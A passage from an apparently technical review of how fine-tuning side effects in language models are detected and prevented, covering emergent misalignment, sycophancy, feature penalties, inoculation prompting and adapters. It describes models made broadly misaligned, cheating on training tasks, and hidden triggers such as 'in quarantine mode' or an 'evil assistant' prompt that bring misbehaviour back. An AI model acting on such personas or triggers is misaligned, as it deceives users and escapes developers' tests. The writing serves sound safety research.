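The result with selected examples is the most encouraging for a developer who can't foresee every side effect. To protect against insecure code, Kaczér and colleagues chose the examples using models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice, and the defense still worked. Examples chosen using known failures can therefore offer some protection against a new source of the same problem. But all these datasets produce broadly similar harm, so it is less clear whether examples chosen this way would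 stop an agreeable assistant from becoming sycophantic.

The protection may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite another group's finding that a model trained with a KL penalty became misaligned after a little more training without the penalty.

### What a test can rule out

Projection, gates and divergence penalties are all limited by the developer's choice of inputs. Projection protects the activations the developer collected, a gate relies on the messages used to build the detector, and a penalty limits divergence on the sampled prompts. The developer could therefore check the edited model on many new prompts.

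Suppose a developer tries 300 independent prompts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering this limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 prompts without a failure. If the judge detects only half of the failures, both limits double.

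The result applies only to the kinds of prompt that the developer sampled. If all 300 prompts are everyday questions, the test provides no statistical evidence about users in distress. Even a sample of real conversations can easily miss a problem in a small group. If 1% of conversations involve distress and the edited model fails in 30% of those, the overall failure rate is 0.3%, and a test of 300 conversations has a 41% chance of finding no failures.

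The prompts also have to be independent. Kaczér and colleagues' general test has eight questions, each in three formats. More replies would measure the misalignment rate on these questions more precisely, but would reveal little about the rate on other questions.

### Automated searches for side effects

A test for failures also requires someone to decide what counts as a failure. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a method that looks for differences without a fixed list. It has three main steps:

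1. The original and edited models reply to the same prompts, grouped by topic.
2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 replies from each model and describes how they differ.
3. A second language model reads the description and a new reply, without being told which model wrote it, and scores how well the reply fits each model.

Pope and colleagues keep a description only if these scores separate the two models better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested. They first tried the method on models prompted to have a hidden persona, such as one with a particular political view or goal. In every run, at least one description from an unrelated group of prompts identified the persona.

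Pope and colleagues then used ROME, a method that makes rank-one updates, to edit ten facts in Llama 3 8B. The edits hardly changed its scores on a standard persona benchmark, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token after a question about whether the model would say a given statement. But when they let the models reply to the same statements at length, an average of 41 of the 135 descriptions passed the test. On the openings of Wikipedia sentences, 37 of 50 passed.

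The edited model often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the USSR, probably because one of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. It also endorsed dominance more often and was more likely to justify harm or deception. If this result is right, ten rank-one edits to facts changed something close to a value, and a benchmark designed to measure such values did not detect the change because it measured only one token.

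The evidence for the change in ethics is weaker than for the change in topic. A description often combines several differences and can pass the test because of only one. The broader themes come from a language model's summary of the descriptions that passed, and Pope and colleagues did not test the themes separately. The differences on persona statements were also modest. Given one reply from each model, the scores would rank the two correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These results come from one set of ten edits, so other edits could have different effects.

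The method's results also depend on the choice of prompts. Pope and colleagues applied it to a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. With persona statements as prompts, none of the 135 descriptions passed, so a developer who tried only those would have found no side effects. With Wikipedia openings, about 10 of 50 passed, and the edited model more often left blanks or gave people the wrong profession.

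Research on personality editing often uses much narrower checks. Ju and colleagues tested their edits for side effects with MMLU, where Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score fell from 64.8% to between 63.2% and 63.5%. They reasonably conclude that the edits do little harm to general capabilities. But like the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models passed, MMLU doesn't measure sycophancy or changes in values. A broader search can be inexpensive. Pope and colleagues estimate that generating and testing each description costs about $0.09, so checking all 135 groups of persona statements would cost about $12, not counting the cost of running the two models.

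## Limiting which features and components training can use

A developer whose agreeable assistant has become sycophantic knows which side effect to prevent. Protecting the model's behavior on a list of inputs would do little, because the sycophancy appears on the same prompts as the agreeableness. The developer can try to stop training from strengthening the features behind sycophancy, or supply the sycophancy from outside the trained weights so that training adds less of it to them. Researchers have tested both approaches mostly on emergent misalignment, where the side effect is easy to count.

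### Removing a direction during training

Concept-ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, deletes chosen directions from the residual stream while the model trains. The developer first finds directions that represent the unwanted concept, using principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder, and then projects them out of the activations at every training step. For a direction v of length 1, the activation vector h becomes

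h − (v·h)v

If v is (1, 0) and the activation h is (3, 4), later layers receive (0, 4) after v is projected out. The developer stops projecting once training ends, so the deployed model runs normally.

While the projection is in place, later layers can't read anything written along v. If v represents a malicious persona, strengthening it no longer makes the training replies more likely. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method also projects the backward pass. So when a matrix writes just before the projection, the error vector that reaches it has no component along v, and the gradient step adds nothing in that direction.

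Drake and Eberstadt report that concept-ablation fine-tuning cut emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral Small 24B. Their own version, persona-orthogonal fine-tuning, needs no search for concepts and projects out a single misalignment direction, computed as in their transplant experiments. They applied it while training rank-32 adapters on insecure code in the general-purpose 32B Qwen model. Afterwards, 1.6% of the model's replies were misaligned, compared with 4.75% after ordinary training and 4.4% when they projected out a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% with the random projection, so it kept most of the narrow skill. Each figure comes from one training run.

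About a third of the misalignment remained, perhaps because other directions can produce part of the same effect. The direction to remove also depends on the data, because misalignment directions from different harmful datasets overlap only weakly after whitening. Projecting out the direction learned from insecure code might barely affect the one that bad financial advice strengthens.

### Penalizing selected features

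In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) leave the unwanted features in place but add a penalty during training for strengthening them. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on incorrect financial advice until it was broadly misaligned, then searched the features of a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 of 32, much like the search for persona features in GPT-4o. They considered features whose average activity had either risen or fallen. They kept a feature if steering along it in one direction made the original model misaligned and steering in the opposite direction made the misaligned model behave better, then selected the 20 with the strongest effects.

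The new step is the training penalty. For a feature that rises in the misaligned model, the penalty at each token is

max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activity in the model being trained and z₀ its activity in a frozen copy of the original. If z₀ is 2, then a rise to 3 costs 1, a rise to 5 costs 9 and a fall to 1 costs nothing. Features that fall in the misaligned model get the opposite penalty. A multiplier λ sets how much the total counts against the ordinary training loss.

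Without the penalty, 40% of replies to a separate set of prompts were misaligned. With λ at 1,000, the rate was 21% and the replies were about as coherent as before. With λ at 100,000, the rate was 2.8%, but 12% of replies were incoherent. Freezing all the layers after layer 20 worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% while keeping coherence close to normal.

Penalizing the 20 features from financial advice also worked on other training data. Averaged over six domains, one setting of the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%, raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points and lowered the model's success at the narrow task by 4.1%. Penalizing random features, or the features that had changed most, had less effect or none. The steering tests therefore seem to have identified features that help cause the misalignment.

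However, these figures come from a single pass over the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned with the later layers frozen, so it did not depend on changes to those layers. When they replaced the activations at layer 20 with the original model's as the model generated each new token, the misalignment disappeared. The signal must therefore already have been present at that layer, in directions the penalty did not cover. A second search found more features there that could steer the model toward misalignment, and penalizing these along with the original set kept the misalignment rate lower.

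A penalty on listed features thus seems to delay the side effect rather than prevent it. A developer who blocked 20 sycophancy features would face the same problem, since several different vectors can often produce the same behavior.

### Steering away from a persona can strengthen it

Drake and Eberstadt found a case where subtracting a persona vector during training made the side effect much worse. They fully fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model on bad medical advice with three training seeds, subtracting the vector from the model's activations throughout, and then tested it without the subtraction.

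Ordinary training on this data left 24.2% of replies misaligned on average. The stronger of two subtractions raised the average to 49.7%, with an increase of 23 to 27 points in every seed. In the seed with results for both strengths, the rate rose from 24.0% to 37.8% with the weaker subtraction and 51.2% with the stronger. Steering with random directions of the same size instead gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%, at or below the baseline for each seed, so the increase did not come from disturbing the activations in general.

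Their explanation is that training compensates. Suppose the original model's activations measure 1 along the persona direction, and the training replies become most likely when they measure 3. The weights then have to add 2. If the developer subtracts 2 at every step, the weights have to add 4 to reach the same point, and the extra 2 is still there when the subtraction stops:

| During training, the developer | Weights add | After training |
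|---|---|---|
| does nothing | 2 | 3 |
| subtracts 2 | 4 | 5 |
| adds 2 | 0 | 1 |
| projects the direction out | 0 | 1 |

The third row is preventative steering, introduced in the 2025 work on persona vectors. The added vector supplies the trait during training, so changing the weights to produce it would not lower the loss. This prevented nearly all the broad misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' trials, which included training on bad medical advice. But a developer can add too much. If the model starts at 1 and the training data calls for 3, a vector that adds 5 makes the weights subtract 3. The deployed model, without the vector, ends at −2, with less of the trait than it had originally. An assistant treated this way for sycophancy might become needlessly contrary.

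Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing a direction is safe only when the persona is a shortcut for a task the model could learn another way, as they believe it is for insecure code in their 32B model. Their evidence for the danger comes from subtracting the direction rather than projecting it out. After subtraction, the model can still lower the loss by writing more along the persona direction. Projection removes whatever the model writes along that direction, so training does not push the model to overshoot, although it may find a different direction. The result is therefore a clear warning against steering away from a trait during training and a weaker one against concept-ablation fine-tuning, which uses projection. It also comes from full fine-tuning of a small model, and Drake and Eberstadt infer from the misalignment rates that the model compensated for the subtraction.

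They tried the opposite by steering the 7B model toward the persona while training it on insecure code, and saw no more misalignment than when they steered along random directions. They take this as evidence that broad misalignment isn't just movement along one direction. But preventative steering would produce the same result, because when steering already supplies the persona, training doesn't have to change the weights to produce it.

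### Asking for the unwanted trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting induces the unwanted trait during training with an instruction instead of a vector. The developer adds a request for the trait to the training prompts, trains on the original replies, and leaves the request out after training.

Suppose a flattering reply has a probability of 1% under an ordinary prompt and 60% when the prompt asks for flattery. The loss on that reply, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, is about 4.6 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Training can therefore reduce the loss far less in the second case by making the model flatter people in general. The persona selection model gives a similar explanation, in which a reply that the user requested is weak evidence about the character who wrote it.

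In a simple demonstration from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated questions in English, but often still in capitals. It used capitals less than it did after ordinary training, so the prompt also somewhat weakened the habit they wanted to keep. This weakening did not occur in a Qwen model.

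They then used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including a seemingly harmless one that expressed only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Misalignment fell sharply on all three, while the models kept the narrow behavior. The content of the prompt mattered, because a meaningless string had no such effect with the insecure code dataset. Neither did a prompt that resembled a successful one but described the coding assistant without mentioning the flaws in the code.

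In a separate paper with the same short title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test to the agreeable assistant. They trained the 2B Gemma model on conversations in which a user proposes a solution to an arithmetic problem and the assistant praises the user, agrees and works through the problem. The user was always right in these conversations, but the model also learned to agree with users who were wrong. Most instructions stating that the user was correct reduced this sycophancy, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the trained problems.

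The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Instructions to praise the user made the model praise users less, but most failed to reduce sycophancy and some increased it. Inoculation can apparently separate praise from agreement, provided the developer asks for the trait they want to reduce.

A developer can partly predict how well an instruction will inoculate a model by checking how strongly it produces the unwanted behavior before training. In four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues tested, the two measures had correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case used a base model that did not follow the instructions, so the check was uninformative.

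Drake and Eberstadt inoculated their 32B model by describing the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested. Misaligned replies fell from 4.75% to 0.0%, and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the base version of the model. Training also no longer moved the activations along the persona direction. However, the share of the model's code that was insecure also fell, from 27.8% to 9.7%, so in this case the prompt suppressed much of the narrow behavior. Suppressing insecure code is welcome, but the same effect would be a problem if the developer wanted the model to learn the narrow behavior.

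Results vary between studies. In Kaczér and colleagues' trials, an evil-assistant prompt prevented less than half of the broad misalignment. Riché and colleagues also cite a 75% to 90% reduction in misalignment in production reinforcement learning, where the misalignment came from models learning to cheat on their tasks.

### When similar prompts appear later

A model can learn to show a trait only when the prompt resembles the one used in training, so tests without such a prompt will miss it. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained 7B Qwen models on five kinds of harmful advice with the evil-assistant prompt. The models gave misaligned replies 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

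That prompt is an open instruction to behave badly, but milder prompts can also bring the trait back. Tan and colleagues found that "You write insecure code", an instruction only to write bad code, made inoculated models broadly misaligned. Kwon and colleagues report that "You write secure code" can too. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that harmless prompts triggered the trait if they were similar in form to the training prompt, even when they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the training replies came from the model itself or included written reasoning.

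The same thing happens with other remedies. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary good replies. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the system prompt asked it to answer as a Python string. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples also remained misaligned under such prompts. Earlier findings that good examples prevent or reverse emergent misalignment may therefore hold only for prompts that don't resemble the harmful training data.

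Similarity in wording doesn't reliably predict which prompts are dangerous. Kwon and colleagues compared the activations just before each reply with the average activations on the inoculated training examples. In the 7B model, this similarity in activations had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the misalignment rate, compared with 0.67 for similarity in prompt text. When they inoculated a model against writing in capitals, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. They chose the layer where the correlation was highest, which favors the activation measure, but this can hardly explain the large gap for capitals. A developer could use the measure to rank candidate triggers before testing them, but not to find triggers that nobody had proposed.

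If a trait comes back because ordinary prompts overlap in meaning with the training prompt, using a word with no prior meaning in the training prompt might prevent this. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested this with a new token that stood for a "quarantine" mode. A model can't associate a new token with bad behavior until it has learned what the token means, so they first trained a base model with 120 billion weights on about 300 million tokens of text describing AI systems that misbehave in quarantine mode and behave well outside it. They then trained the model to give risky advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

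The method worked in part. The share of misaligned replies was 21% on risky-advice questions and 17% on a broad set of other tests, compared with 49% and 41% for a model without the special training. But ordinary English words for similar ideas reopened the mode:

| System prompt, without the new token | Misaligned, risky-advice questions | Misaligned, other tests |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
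| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

When prompts included the word "quarantine", the model was about as misaligned as it would have been without the protective training. These prompts had almost no effect before the risky-advice training, so they did not cause the misbehavior by themselves. The new token had no meaning at first, but the texts that gave it one also linked it to existing words.

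Plain inoculation prompting did better than the neologism method on the risky-advice questions and about as well on the other tests. The neologism method also failed in a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family and gave mixed results in one with 550 billion. More text did not reliably help, since misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens and higher with 1.8 billion.

### Adapters that carry the unwanted trait

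Riché and colleagues avoid prompts by storing the unwanted trait in a separate adapter. They train this inoculation adapter only on examples of that trait, freeze it, and attach it while a second adapter learns from the real training data. They then discard the inoculation adapter and keep the second. This uses the same principle as preventative steering, but an adapter can respond differently to different inputs, whereas preventative steering adds the same vector regardless of the input.

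An adapter can also carry a trait that no prompt brings out. In one test, the training replies were in French and written in a cipher the model could not yet use. Inoculation prompting could not stop the model from learning the cipher, because asking the model to use it had no effect. With inoculation adapters, the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher. In their simplest form, adapters also left far fewer triggers, which are prompts that could bring an unwanted trait back. Two variants with trainable gates kept more of the wanted trait but created more triggers, many more in one case.

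Riché and colleagues compared the methods in nine setups, each with a wanted trait, such as citing academic references, and an unwanted one, such as sycophancy. On average, inoculation adapters gave the best trade-offs, followed by preventative steering and inoculation prompting. Concept-ablation fine-tuning and a penalty on output divergence did worse. The confidence intervals were wide, and the ranking varied between setups. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their method, BLOCK-EM, beat inoculation prompting, preventative steering and a divergence penalty. Neither study compared BLOCK-EM with inoculation adapters.

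The two studies also measure different things. BLOCK-EM was tested on keeping bad advice within one field, and a method can do well on that test by limiting all generalization. Riché and colleagues point out that developers rarely want this. An agreeable assistant should be agreeable well beyond its training examples, so tests that also require the wanted trait to generalize are closer to a real trait edit.

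### Models trained to keep behaviors apart

An inoculation adapter gives one trait its own weights, which the developer can then remove. If a whole model worked like this, a developer could infer much more about an edit's effects from the number and location of the weights it changed. Premise 2 of the argument for small edits, that each behavior depends on its own parameters, would then be true because of how the model was trained.

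Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to achieve this by choosing which weights each training example can change. In ordinary masked training, weight i changes by −η mᵢ gᵢ, with the same mask for every example. In gradient routing the mask depends on the example x:

change in weight i = −η mᵢ(x) gᵢ

A developer could let examples of sycophancy update only one block of neurons while other examples update the rest of the model. Deleting the block should then remove sycophancy and little else.

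In a small image model, Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of an internal code and 5 to 9 to the other. A new decoder trained on only the second half could reconstruct only the digits 5 to 9. They also trained language models with extra neurons for a chosen subject, such as forests in children's stories, and later deleted those neurons. The deletion slightly damaged other abilities, but a short round of further training repaired the damage. In a 2025 follow-up, Shilov and colleagues removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and restoring it took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as after a standard method for making models forget.

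The main drawback is that the developer has to decide what to separate before or during the main training, and label at least some of the data. Cloud and colleagues found that labeling only part of it can be enough, because the model also comes to use the chosen weights for unlabeled examples of the same kind. This is useful for isolating knowledge of biology but could cause trouble for traits. A considerate reply that avoids correcting the user is an example of both agreeableness and sycophancy, so routing it to the sycophancy block might also put some of the model's agreeableness there.

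Weight-sparse transformers can be trained without labels. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. (Here the whole model is sparse, whereas a sparse update changes a few weights in a model that stays dense.) For simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they removed every component the model didn't need. The set of remaining components was about 16 times smaller than in dense models that predicted text equally well.

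Making the weights sparser reduced capability at a given model size. Making the sparse models larger recovered some of it, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so building a competitive chat assistant this way is far from feasible.

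Smaller circuits can still overlap. If two behaviors each used a random 16% of a model's components, each would share about 16% of its components with the other, and if each used 1%, about 1%. But agreeableness and sycophancy are related, so even a very sparse model might use the same few neurons in both to detect that a user wants agreement.
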